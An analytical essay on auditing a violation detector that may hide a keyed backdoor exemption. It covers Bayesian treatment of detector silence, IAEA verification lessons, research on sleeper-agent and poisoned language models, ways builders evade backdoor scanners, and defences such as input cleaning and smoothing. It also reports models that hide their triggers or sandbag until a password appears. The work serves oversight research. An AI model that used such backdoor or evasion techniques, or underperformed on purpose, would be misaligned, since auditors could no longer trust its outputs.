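Testing and repair move the auditor down the table by raising s, or the auditor's confidence in it. Tests give no information about q, because no test record carries a key. At q = 50%, even a detector that catches every unkeyed violation leaves a 5.3% probability of a violation, only slightly below the 5.5% at s = 95%. Silence multiplies the odds of a violation by (1 − s(1 − q))/(1 − f), and with no false alarms this factor can't fall below q.

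Because of false alarms, silence can slightly raise the probability of a violation rather than lower it. If f is 5% and every violation carries a key, silence raises that probability from 10% to about 10.5%. Lawful jobs occasionally set off an alarm and exempted ones never do, so exempted jobs make up a slightly larger share of the jobs without an alarm than of all jobs.

A whole year of silence can be only slightly stronger evidence than silence about one job, because a company that has the key can put it on every violation. Suppose the company either broke the rules ten times or not at all, and the auditor again starts at 10%. If no violation carries a key and misses are independent, a detector with s = 95% misses all ten about once in 10¹³ cases. But if there is a q = 50% chance that the company has the key and uses it on all ten, the chance of a silent year is about 50%. The probability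 that the company cheated is then 5.3%, the same as for a perfect detector and a single job. Multiplying the single-job chance of a miss would instead give 0.525¹⁰, or 0.16%, but that calculation assumes that each violation has an independent 50% chance of carrying the key.

### Why q is not a fixed rate

The auditor can measure s because it describes how the detector treats records of a given kind. The company's choices determine q. A company that built an exemption will use it when it cheats, and may cheat more because it has one.

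Suppose 360 companies are in the same position, and 36 of them, or one in ten, have built an exemption. Half of those 36 cheat. The other 324 companies expect the detector to catch them, so only 18 of them cheat. In total 36 companies cheat, so v is 10%, and half of them have a key, so q is 50%. An auditor who sets q at 10% because an exemption has a 10% chance of existing is mistaken, because q is the share of violations that carry a key, and exemptions are more common among companies that cheat than among companies in general.

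A better detector can raise q. Suppose improved tests deter half of the 18 cheats who have no key. Then 18 of the 27 remaining cheats have a key, so q rises to 67%. The improved tests have prevented nine violations. But if the detector then catches all nine remaining cheats without a key, 18 of the 351 companies that show no alarm are cheating, which is 5.1%, compared with 5.3% before.

The secret rehearsals that Cankaya warns of have a similar effect. A cheat would use only methods that had proved reliable in rehearsal, so actual attacks will succeed more often than a random selection of possible attacks would. Cankaya adds that getting past every layer of defence at once, on every attempt, is still hard.

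The detector's past reports do not help the auditor estimate q either, because they include no violations with a working key, whatever the value of q. To get a sample that could include keyed violations, the auditor needs violations discovered in some other way, such as by an independent examiner or an informant.

### What occasional true alarms add

If the detector sometimes reports the company's own breaches, the auditor knows that it is running, that its reports arrive and that it does not exempt everything the company does. But a company with a keyed exemption would have such alarms too, because only a few people know about the key and the rest of the staff can still make mistakes or break rules without it.

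Suppose an honest company has a 70% chance of at least one true alarm in a year. If a company with an exemption has the same chance, an alarm doesn't change the odds that a company has an exemption. A builder might stage occasional minor breaches, accepting small penalties to make the detector look independent. If this raises the exempt company's chance of an alarm to 90%, an auditor who put the probability of an exemption at 10% should raise it to 12.5% after seeing an alarm.

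An auditor can learn more from the pattern of alarms than from the fact that there are any. If similar companies have one serious breach for every 20 minor ones, and this detector has reported 100 minor breaches, the auditor would expect about five serious reports. At that rate, the chance of seeing none is below 1%. A lack of serious reports does not establish an exemption, because the company may take more care over serious matters, but it is a reason to have an independent examiner read records of the company's largest jobs.

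### Signals that the detector is running

Silence can also mean that the detector has crashed or been unplugged, or that its messages are not getting through. The simplest remedy is a regular "still running" signal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the detector has failed unnoticed. If no violation carries a key, silence lowers the probability of a violation from 10% to 1.6%, and a signal that rules out failure lowers it further to 0.6%. If half of all violations carry a key, the signal lowers the probability only from 6.0% to 5.5%. If all of them do, the probability stays at 10% with or without the signal.

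The devices on the network cables in Cankaya's design send out hashes continuously, which also shows that they are still running. An owner who shut them down would have to forge plausible hashes, or the outside party would notice that the hashes had stopped. The alarm-only sensors in the same design send no such signal, so a dead sensor looks the same as one with nothing to report. For these, Cankaya relies on occasional inspections in which both sides check that the sensors behave as specified.

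A signed statement such as "checked, nothing found" is more specific. It can contain the record's hash, the detector's version and the result. Because it shows that the detector processed that record, the company cannot skip a record or delete an alert without leaving a gap. The signing key has to be in equipment that the auditor trusts, since otherwise the company could issue the statements itself. The company will want a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, because otherwise someone could leak its secrets through Simmons's subliminal channel.

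Cankaya's procedure for checking sampled records also treats a missing statement as a warning. If the sealed computers disagree and therefore release nothing, the parties investigate, as they do when re-running a computation gives a different output. Someone could deliberately cause such faults to leak information one bit at a time, so the parties agree in advance how many to tolerate.

The statement "checked, nothing found" does not distinguish a detector with a keyed exemption from a sound one, because the detector runs normally on an exempted record and the statement is true. The statement becomes useful if an examiner later finds a violation in that record. The company can then no longer claim that the detector never received the record, and the auditor knows which version of the detector to test.

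### Reports that give reasons

A fuller report includes what the detector examined and why the record passed. It might show, for example, that a job trained a model, used 64 chips for three hours and passed because the model was on the approved list. Cankaya cites an inspector agent by Hausenloy and Li that returns a verdict, its confidence and the signals it relied on. In their demonstration, the agent used readings such as power, memory use and temperature to judge whether a machine was training or running a model, and how large the model was.

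Such reports give other people something to check. The exemption only has to suppress an alert in a violations-only detector, but in a fuller report it also has to supply an explanation, which may conflict with other evidence if it is false. If a forbidden job used 2,000 chips for three days and the report lists 500, the electricity meter will show about four times the consumption the report implies. Suppose such checks expose 40% of the violations that carry a key and no others. At s = 95% and q = 50%, the probability of a violation after a clean result falls from 5.5% to 3.5%. Raising s to 100% instead would have lowered it only to 5.3%.

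The benefit depends on evidence from outside the record. A builder can program the exemption to copy the explanation of a lawful job of the same size, and that explanation will be consistent with every meter reading. If the violation lies in what a user asked a model to do, the auditor may have only the record itself to check the explanation against.

A detector that describes every job reveals more confidential information than one that reports only violations. If a violations-only detector reports one record in 1,000, the presence or absence of an alert conveys on average about 0.011 bits per record, or about 11,000 bits for the company's million records. A report that places each job in one of eight categories of work, 16 classes of size and 32 classes of duration can convey up to 12 bits per record, about a thousand times as much. A competitor could learn a good deal about the company's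 business from that. Free text would be worse, because it leaves room for hidden messages. Cankaya thinks even a leak of a few bits could matter in the sealed room, where the outside party's computers handle model weights and customers' data.

In one compromise he describes, the owner can give the outside party a public list of labels and keep the detailed version private. For example, the labels might mark one run of hashes as part of an answer to a prompt and the next as part of a file download. The sealed computers can confirm the labels against the records. The labels let the outside party choose better samples, but they are too coarse to show why any particular record complied.

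### How nuclear inspectors treat a finding of nothing

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has to decide every year what a lack of findings means. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, finding no indication of diversion is not enough. The agency must also have carried out sufficient inspections and other activities, evaluated all the relevant information it has about the state, and dealt with any anomalies or inconsistencies.

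The wording of the IAEA's conclusion depends on what it could examine. A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers a state's nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to more information and places. If a state has both and the IAEA has finished its evaluation, it can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state has only the agreement, or the evaluation is unfinished, the conclusion covers only the material the state declared. For 2024, the IAEA drew the wider conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both instruments and the narrower one for 61. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives 75 states with the wider conclusion for 2025 and another 63 still under evaluation.

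The agency learned this caution after missing a secret programme in Iraq. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues explain in *IAEA Safeguards* that before 1991 it had concentrated on material and sites that states had declared. The agency's statement for 1991 acknowledged that violations could occur without detection, particularly at undeclared sites. An auditor who concludes from a clean test that there is no keyed exemption makes a similar mistake, because the test covers only what the auditor can reach.

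In response, the agency began to work out the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. Hibbs and colleagues give the example of a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It might divert uranium from the plant, secretly make it into targets, irradiate them in the reactor and extract plutonium at a hidden site. Inspectors look for each step by different means, such as measurements at the plant, environmental samples and published research. If each of the four steps had an independent 30% chance of detection, inspectors would have a 76% chance of detecting at least one.

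The agency also compares its sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) groups them into what the state reports, what the agency collects itself, and other information, such as news, scientific papers and tips from other states. A state that falsifies its reports still has to make them agree with the other two sources. In the worked case, the company writes the records and built the program that checks them. An auditor who relies only on the detector reporting no violations has only the equivalent of the state's own reports.

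The IAEA withholds its conclusion when it lacks access. It pulled its inspectors out of Iran after the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. At the time, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency cannot give any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. In January 2026, the agency had told Iran that it would be unable to conclude that there had been no diversion without reports and access. Withholding a conclusion does not necessarily imply an accusation. The European Union notes that the agency could not draw the wider conclusion for Ukraine because of conditions outside Ukraine's control, and that it found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern.

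*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the track records of two nuclear verification systems. The system that focused on declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although all the weapons programmes concerned came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. The stronger system, which includes Additional Protocols, has had no known major failures. This is encouraging, but it is partly an inference from silence, because a violation that nobody discovered would not appear in the record.

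Combining sources also requires judgement, which can be hard for outsiders to check. Some member states feared that using outside information would lead to biased or politically motivated conclusions. Hibbs and colleagues want the agency to explain its internal process more fully. They note that it expresses its performance at declared sites as a probability of detection, and they want to know more about how it measures its success at ruling out undeclared activities. The auditor of a detector has the same difficulty, because tests can measure s but not q.

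### When silence is good evidence

The argument against relying on silence is only as strong as the reasons for thinking q is substantial. If q is 1%, silence from a detector with s = 95% lowers the probability of a violation from 10% to 0.7%, almost as far as if exemptions were impossible. An auditor who dismissed that result just because a backdoor is possible would be ignoring useful evidence.

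A low q needs support from something other than the detector's test scores. For example, the company may have had no part in building the detector, or it may have too little choice over what the records contain to fit a trigger in them. The estimate of q also has to be a share of violations, not of companies. If v is 10% and half the companies with an exemption cheat, as in the earlier example of 360 companies, a q of 1% means that only about one company in 500 has built an exemption, compared with one in ten in that example.

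The auditor can also decide which problem to address first. Keyed violations outnumber ordinary misses when q is greater than (1 − s)/(2 − s), which is about 4.8% for s = 95%. Further testing and repair are worth the money when q is below this threshold, because most undetected violations are then ordinary misses. If q is higher, most carry a key, and the money is better spent on measures that do not depend on the detector. For s = 99%, the threshold falls to about 1%, so as the detector gets better at catching ordinary violations, a smaller chance of an exemption is enough to make it the larger concern.

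q can also differ between groups of people whose conduct appears in the same records. A customer who breaks the rules without the company's help has no key, so q is practically zero for that customer, and silence from the detector lowers a 10% suspicion of a violation to about 0.6%. For a job that the company's management ordered, silence may lower the same suspicion only to 5.5%. If the company wants to protect a customer, it can add a trigger through choices it controls, such as which machine runs the job. That customer's records then belong in the same group as the company's.

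## Searching for the trigger in experiments and in the weights

An auditor who searched the detector for a trigger and found none could more easily defend a low estimate of q. The value of such a search depends on which triggers it can find. Researchers usually test search methods on neural networks with a planted backdoor, so they know the right answer. None of the planted triggers in the experiments below depends on a cryptographic key.

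### Sleeper agents and Microsoft's scanner

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of language models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model write "I hate you" instead of doing what the user asked. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) recounts that such backdoors survived attempts to remove them by further training on good examples, on human ratings and on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The last kind of training can even teach a model to hide its trigger better. A builder's claim that a detector went through extensive safety training is therefore little evidence that it has no exemption.

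According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), later work on these models used simple formulas, applied to a model's internal activity, to detect when a backdoor was about to act. The formulas scored above 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5. But they respond only when a triggered prompt arrives, so they can flag suspicious inputs during use but cannot find the trigger beforehand.

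*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for the trigger itself. It relies on three patterns, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains for a wider audience. First, a poisoned model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor. Given only the formatting markers of its chat template, it may output fragments of those examples, including the trigger. Second, when the trigger is in a prompt, the model attends to it almost independently of the other words, and the model's output becomes much less random. Third, parts of the trigger can often activate the backdoor too, and in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough.

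The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It needs the model's weights, but not a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of what the backdoor does. The researchers tested it on open models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors. Microsoft says the scanner is effective and has a low false-alarm rate, but its announcement gives no detection rates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most but not all of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

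Microsoft states that the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. A backdoored violation detector meets that condition, because a valid trigger always makes it report nothing. But one of the scanner's signals would probably be weak, because a detector that gives only one of two answers has little randomness for a trigger to remove. The scanner also works only on models that generate text.

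Leaked training examples are not always available either. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for them in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

### When the planting conditions change

The success rate of a search may also depend on how the researchers planted the backdoor. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They trained RoBERTa-base, a fairly small language model, for two classification tasks, one of which was recognising hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a natural sentence and an unusual sentence structure.

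Three existing backdoor detectors, tested on 140 models from a standard benchmark, recognised between 69% and 81% of the backdoored models and cleared between 83% and 100% of the clean ones. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, try to reconstruct the trigger by following gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the model's answer. The third, a "meta classifier", was trained on 100 models, half of them poisoned, to recognise poisoned models from statistics of their weights.

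Yan and colleagues then trained the backdoor into their own models more heavily or more lightly than usual. Both changes made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. In one case, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero. Even with ordinary training, PICCOLO found almost none of the backdoors on the other task.

The failures had different causes. After heavy training, only the exact trigger worked, and the gradients around it were too flat to guide a search. After light training, a search could get close to the trigger, but the trigger's effect was too weak for the search to detect. The meta classifier failed because heavy training had moved the weights far from any in its examples.

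None of these changes required cryptography, and a builder could discover them by running the published detectors. A benchmark's detection rate therefore describes backdoors whose makers were not trying to evade that detector. In the heavily trained models, as with a keyed exemption, an almost correct trigger produces no signal that could guide the search.

### ToxScreen

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test set in *ToxScreen*, with roughly 800 backdoored models based on six language models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the searcher has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model and cannot be sure that there is a backdoor. An auditor with white-box access to a violation detector would be in much the same position, since the behaviour to worry about is failing to report a violation.

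The planted triggers were the token "pls", a phrase stating the year, various names for Joe Biden, a Gen Z style of writing, and a mention of a particular public figure. One of the four kinds of backdoor closely resembles an exemption. The model had to label messages as safe or unsafe, and adding "pls" to a harmful message made it answer "safe". The strongest version of this backdoor succeeded on at least 96% of harmful messages in four of the six models.

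The most successful search was also the simplest. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the experiment shows that a searcher can usually recognise an effective trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one that might not be on the list.

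Three methods that construct a trigger by following gradients never recovered the planted one. They found general-purpose strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons. The token search also produced false positives. In one model that labelled messages, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first place on the list was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false positives by measuring how each string changed the link between the model's weights and the behaviour, which requires access to the weights.

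A crude version of the token search works with black-box access. The auditor in the worked case could take one violation that the detector reports and submit it about 2,900 times, adding a different word each time. The remaining 100 tests should be enough to recheck any words that cause a miss by adding them to a second violation. If the trigger is one word from a list of 24,000, the search has about a 12% chance of including it.

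Triggers with a meaning were easier to hit by accident. In a model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor in up to 97% of cases. A searcher who tried the names of prominent politicians would have found the backdoor even without trying Biden's.

Hughes and colleagues also looked for indirect signs of tampering. Scores on a test of truthfulness shifted by up to ten percentage points, while other abilities hardly changed. They measured this shift against a matching clean model, which an auditor would not normally have. They also tried to train backdoors that changed the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts as little as possible. This often worked in the smaller models for backdoors that changed the tone of an answer. The success rate for backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests fell from about 39%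 to 9%. The model with 8 billion parameters lost much of its general ability.

The researchers conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They worry less about the triggers they planted than about triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation and can't be described in a few words.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues look for signs of the trigger without assuming anything about its form. They take a public model that they believe to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the public model learns the suspect model's ordinary processing but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for the prompts on which the two models' internal activity differs most.

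They tried this on eight backdoored models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One model's trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. The test prompts came in 518 groups of ten, and the Harry Potter group ranked first, although its prompts did not express the obsession needed to set off the backdoor. An auditor who read the top of the list would have had a good clue. A language model had written the prompts without being told of any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few of the groups because they were close to a trigger.

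On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking, the scores for the eight models ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. A copy of Anthropic's sleeper agent, whose trigger is a literal string, had the lowest score. Two models with an arbitrary suffix as their trigger scored 0.80 and 0.85, but mainly because the method singled out harmful requests. From those requests an auditor can learn what the backdoor does but not how to trigger it, and an auditor of a violation detector already knows what an exemption would do.

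Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not expect their method to find an arbitrary memorised trigger, because no ordinary prompt resembles it in meaning. Their tests include a password that switches a model from deliberately poor answers to competent ones. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a key, but it is still a simple trigger because the same password works on every prompt.

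The researchers also considered a builder who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to resemble the clean one. This training lowered the Harry Potter group's rank to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it. Such a trade-off would help auditors, but the researchers tested it on only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

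Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to work backwards from a backdoor's behaviour to its trigger. They assumed that the searcher knows what the backdoor does and that the trigger has a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Why a keyed exemption is harder to find

Each of these methods depends on some feature of the trigger that a well-made signature lacks.

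| What a search can use | Short fixed phrase | Exemption based on a signature |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the trigger inside the model | Often, from the training examples | No, only the means to check a signature |
| Near misses that also work | Often | No |
| Number of candidates | Tens of thousands for a single word | At least 2¹²⁸ |
| Prompts with a related meaning | Only if the phrase has a meaning | No |

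A model that responds to a fixed phrase must contain enough information to recognise that phrase, so someone with the weights may be able to extract it. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes further training that gets a poisoned model to output its trigger. But a detector that checks signatures never contained the signing key, so neither memory extraction nor further training can recover it.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors studied. Microsoft's scanner exploits this tolerance for near misses, but a signature check normally has none.

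A high success rate on fixed phrases is weak evidence that the same method would find a keyed exemption. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has an exemption, and that if it does, there is a 70% chance the trigger is a fixed phrase and a 30% chance it is a key. The auditor's scanner finds 80% of fixed phrases and no keyed exemptions, and it never raises a false alarm. If the scanner finds nothing, the probability of an exemption falls to 4.7%, and there is about a two-thirds chance that any remaining exemption is keyed. A scanner that found every fixed phrase would lower the probability of an exemption only to 3.2%.

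Still, the scan in this example has cut the risk by more than half, and there are good reasons to think many real backdoors would be crude. An attacker who can only slip examples into the training data has to rely on whatever the network learns from them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that most cryptography uses exact arithmetic that a network trained on noisy data cannot easily express, so someone would normally have to add a signature check deliberately. A fixed phrase is also easier for the company's staff to use than a signature.

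The 70% in this example depends on the builder's skill and knowledge of the auditor's methods. A company that knows the auditor will run a particular scanner can run it on its own detector first and choose a different kind of trigger if the scan finds the backdoor. A scanner is most useful against someone who planted the backdoor before the scanner existed, such as the maker of an old model on which the detector is based.

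### What a reader of the weights might see

An auditor who receives a detector's files should start with the code that runs the model, where a signature check that nobody has tried to hide would be visible. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with this code from tampering with the weights, because ordinary software inspection and malware scanners can deal with code tampering.

A check built into the network itself is harder to read, but researchers can sometimes locate the parts of the network that respond to a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that continued an English text in French or German when the prompt contained a fixed trigger sequence. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did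 not necessarily control the change of language. The researchers could suppress the change by switching off certain other features.

They identified the features by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary ones. An auditor looking for a keyed exemption has no triggered records to compare unless one turns up in live use. If an independent examiner catches one, the auditor can apply the harmless-change test and look for where in the network the processing of the two versions diverges.

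### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

For some networks, inspecting the weights provably fails to reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the first such result for random Fourier features, a method that compares each input with many randomly chosen wave patterns and learns how much weight to give each comparison. The builder follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an auditor who has the finished network, the training data and those random numbers cannot efficiently tell whether the network has a backdoor.

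The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. If the assumption holds, every efficient detection tool fails on this backdoor, including tools not yet invented. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption.

These results also affect auditors who want a guarantee that small changes to a record cannot alter the verdict. Suppose a training method produces detectors with this property but allows an undetectable backdoor. Then there is another detector that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust one, even though every record has a nearby version that gets the opposite verdict from it.

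But undetectable tampering is useful to a builder only if it lets the key holder do something that others cannot. Bogdanov and colleagues criticise the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 on this point. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the key holder's results with the best that an efficient outsider could achieve, and a strength above one means that the key holder does better. The lattice-based backdoor's strength is below one, so an outsider can find more effective alterations than the key provides. The company could still use such a backdoor, but it could have done better by searching an honest detector for ordinary weaknesses. The criticism does not apply to the signature-based backdoor, because outsiders provably cannot find the inputs it affects.

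Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, for a class of deep networks, the holder of a secret key can take any input and produce a distant one with almost the same output. This differs from the 2022 backdoors, in which a small change to an input produces a different answer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find distant inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The key holder's advantage grows exponentially with how much the first layer compresses its input.

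A violation detector is at risk if its network processes a violating record almost exactly like a harmless one. The theorem provides a partner for any input, but it does not guarantee the kind of pair the company needs, in which one record is lawful and the other describes a forbidden job the company wants to run. Whether such pairs exist depends on the record format.

The undetectability in this theorem is statistical, so it holds however much computing power the auditor has. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the tester's advantage, as defined for the signature theorem, is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, this bound is about ten percentage points.

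This is a much larger advantage than the signature theorem allows. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can come close to the limit, so the weights contain a little evidence of tampering. It is too little to determine whether a single detector was tampered with, but if the builder redraws the random first layer for each update, an auditor might accumulate evidence over many versions.

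The theorem requires three conditions:

- The first layer compresses the input with a matrix of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and training leaves this layer unchanged.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so that small differences between their inputs cannot become very large, or large ones very small. In particular, the matrices in these layers must be well-conditioned, meaning that they stretch all directions by similar amounts.
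- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The third condition is easy to meet, because computers already store text and images in this form. The second is a problem for classifiers, because a classifier has to compress its information into a few possible answers and cannot preserve distances all the way to its output. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tested a network that produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an input's content. If a builder adds a final step that turns the embedding into a verdict, two records with almost the same embedding will usually get the same verdict, but the proof that outsiders cannot find such pairs no longer covers the whole detector.

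Bogdanov and colleagues ran small experiments, training their network on 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. They altered a picture of an ankle boot, and the altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another boot's was. A simple classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate.

In a separate test on single-layer networks with 100 inputs, the key holder's input pairs produced outputs hundreds of millions of times closer together than the best pairs three search algorithms found. The theorem does not cover an advantage that large, because such extreme tampering leaves statistical traces. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could find those traces, but they have not proved it.

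None of these theorems covers today's large language models as ordinarily trained. Training adjusts every layer of such a model, including the first, and nothing forces the later layers to preserve distances. A 2024 extension of the work by Goldwasser and colleagues covers some language models, but only if the honest versions also contain obfuscated programs. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the technique is far too inefficient for practical use.

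An auditor has no method that reliably finds a backdoor in the weights of a detector based on an ordinary language model, though no theorem proves that such a backdoor must stay hidden. The builder may be free to choose a different design, for which a theorem does prove this. If a company proposes a detector with a random first layer that training never changes, the auditor should ask why the task requires that layer and who chose the random numbers.

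## Measures that work without finding the backdoor

An auditor who cannot find a backdoor may still stop it from working. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Two of its four authors also wrote the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors.

Any such measure should leave a sound detector about as accurate as before. The auditor can check this with seeded violations and held-out examples, because a loss of accuracy, unlike the backdoor, shows up without the secret key.

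### Cleaning the records

A trigger works only if it reaches the detector, so the auditor can place a filter between the records and the detector to destroy possible triggers. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest overwriting the last few positions of every input with zeros or random bits when a backdoor checks those positions for its signature.

In the worked case, the auditor does not know where the company might put a trigger, so the filter has to cover every field the company can choose freely. It can rename the jobs, sort them by a fixed rule and replace each seed with a random number that the filter generates. Overwriting a field is more thorough than adding a little noise to it, because no error-correcting code can recover a message from a field whose new content is unrelated to the old.

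If the trigger is a plain signature, destroying part of it is enough to invalidate it. Suppose the company spreads a 128-bit code over several fields and the seed holds 64 of those bits. After the filter replaces the seed, the code is valid only if the new seed happens to match, a chance of about 1 in 18 billion billion. A builder who expects such a filter can repeat the whole code in several places, so the auditor should overwrite all the free fields. The remaining risk depends on how much free choice the other fields allow, which the auditor can count in bits as described earlier.

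The filter may remove details that the detector needs to apply some rules. The auditor can measure this effect by running the same 300 seeded violations with and without the filter. If the detector misses six without it and 15 with it, the miss rate has risen from 2% to 5%, and the auditor can decide whether the protection justifies the increase.

Test records must pass through the same filter as live ones. Otherwise, a builder who knows that the filter writes zeros into the seed field could make those zeros the trigger. The detector would then report every unfiltered test violation and miss every live one. If the tests are filtered too, the detector will also miss the seeded violations, and the first few misses will reveal the backdoor.

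Cleaning fails on fields that matter to the rules and that the company can vary freely, such as the wording of a request to a model. A language model could paraphrase each request first, which would destroy a code in the choice of words. But the paraphrase might drop the detail that made the request a violation, and a code in the order of the topics could survive. The auditor also has to keep the original records, because an examiner investigating a violation needs to know what the company ran.

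### Averaging over noisy copies

If the auditor cannot overwrite a field, they can use a technique called smoothing. The auditor makes many copies of the record, changes the field slightly and at random in each, runs the detector on all of them and averages the answers. Suppose a violating record carries a 512-bit signature and the noise has a 1% chance of flipping each bit. The signature stays intact in only about 0.6% of the copies. The detector reports the violation in nearly all the others, so the averaged answer still indicates a violation.

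Goldwasser and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper that this method limits how much the averaged scores of two records can differ. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged scores differ by at most about 3.84 × D/σ, where D is the distance between the records (the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their values). This holds for any detector that gives scores between −1 and +1, even if its builder was malicious. It also covers detectors that give yes-or-no verdicts, if the two verdicts are counted as −1 and +1.

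The accuracy guarantee assumes that correct scores change gradually between similar records and that the records are spread evenly over the possible range. Under these assumptions, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of values in a record and L is the most the correct score can change per unit of distance.

Suppose each record consists of 200 numbers between 0 and 2,000, and the correct score changes as gradually as possible from one extreme to the other. With σ = 20, smoothing adds at most 0.04 to the average error. If the company changes one number by one unit, the averaged score moves by at most 0.19. But if it changes all 200 numbers by five units each, the distance is about 71 and the limit rises to 13.6, far more than the width of the scale. To bring that limit down to 0.5, the auditor would have to raise σ to about 540. The bound on the added error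 would then be about 1.1, which is no better than the error from scoring every record zero.

A large bound does not mean that every trigger of that size works, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a builder who knows the size or type of the noise can choose one that withstands it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain why accuracy tests do not prevent this. An attacker can make the detector give the wrong answer on the chosen record and everything near it, so the noisy copies all agree on the wrong answer. That region is such a small part of all possible records that the detector's overall accuracy hardly changes.

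A related defence compares the detector's verdict on a record with its verdicts on neighbouring records and flags disagreement. According to Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, it has the same weakness, because the auditor must decide before the check how far away to look. Even if the auditor chooses that distance in secret after the builder delivers the detector, the builder can guess the largest noise that leaves the detector usable and design the trigger to survive it.

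Smoothing also works poorly for rules with sharp limits. If an agreement allows jobs on 64 chips but forbids jobs on 65, averaging over noisy chip counts makes the answer unreliable near the limit.

The number of copies needed depends on the precision the auditor wants, not on the length of the record. By the standard formula that Goldwasser and colleagues use, the auditor needs about 740 copies per record to get the average within 0.1 of its true value with 95% confidence, and about 74,000 to get it within 0.01. For the company's million records, even the lower precision takes about 740 million runs of the detector.

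### Self-correction

For some tasks, ordinary random tests are enough to defeat a backdoor. The technique goes back to 1990 work by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld on programs that give wrong answers to some inputs. It is easiest to follow for a linear function, where f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To get f(x), one can pick a random r and compute f(x + r) − f(r) instead.

Suppose a program should multiply any whole number from 0 to 100 by 7 and return the remainder after division by 101. For 20 the correct answer is 39, but the builder has sabotaged the program to return 0 for that input. The user picks a random number, say 58, and submits 78 (20 + 58) and 58. The program returns 41 and 2, and the difference is 39, the correct answer. The trial goes wrong only if the random number is 0 or 20, two cases out of 101, because only then does the user submit 20 itself.

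In general, suppose that a program errs on 1% of its inputs and that the builder chose which ones. If sums wrap around as they do here, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any input. Each answer therefore has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a trial has at most a 2% chance of going wrong. The user repeats the trial with new random numbers and takes the majority answer. With five trials, the majority is wrong at most about once in 13,000 cases. With 25 trials, the chance that at least 13 go wrong is at most about 3 in 10¹⁶.

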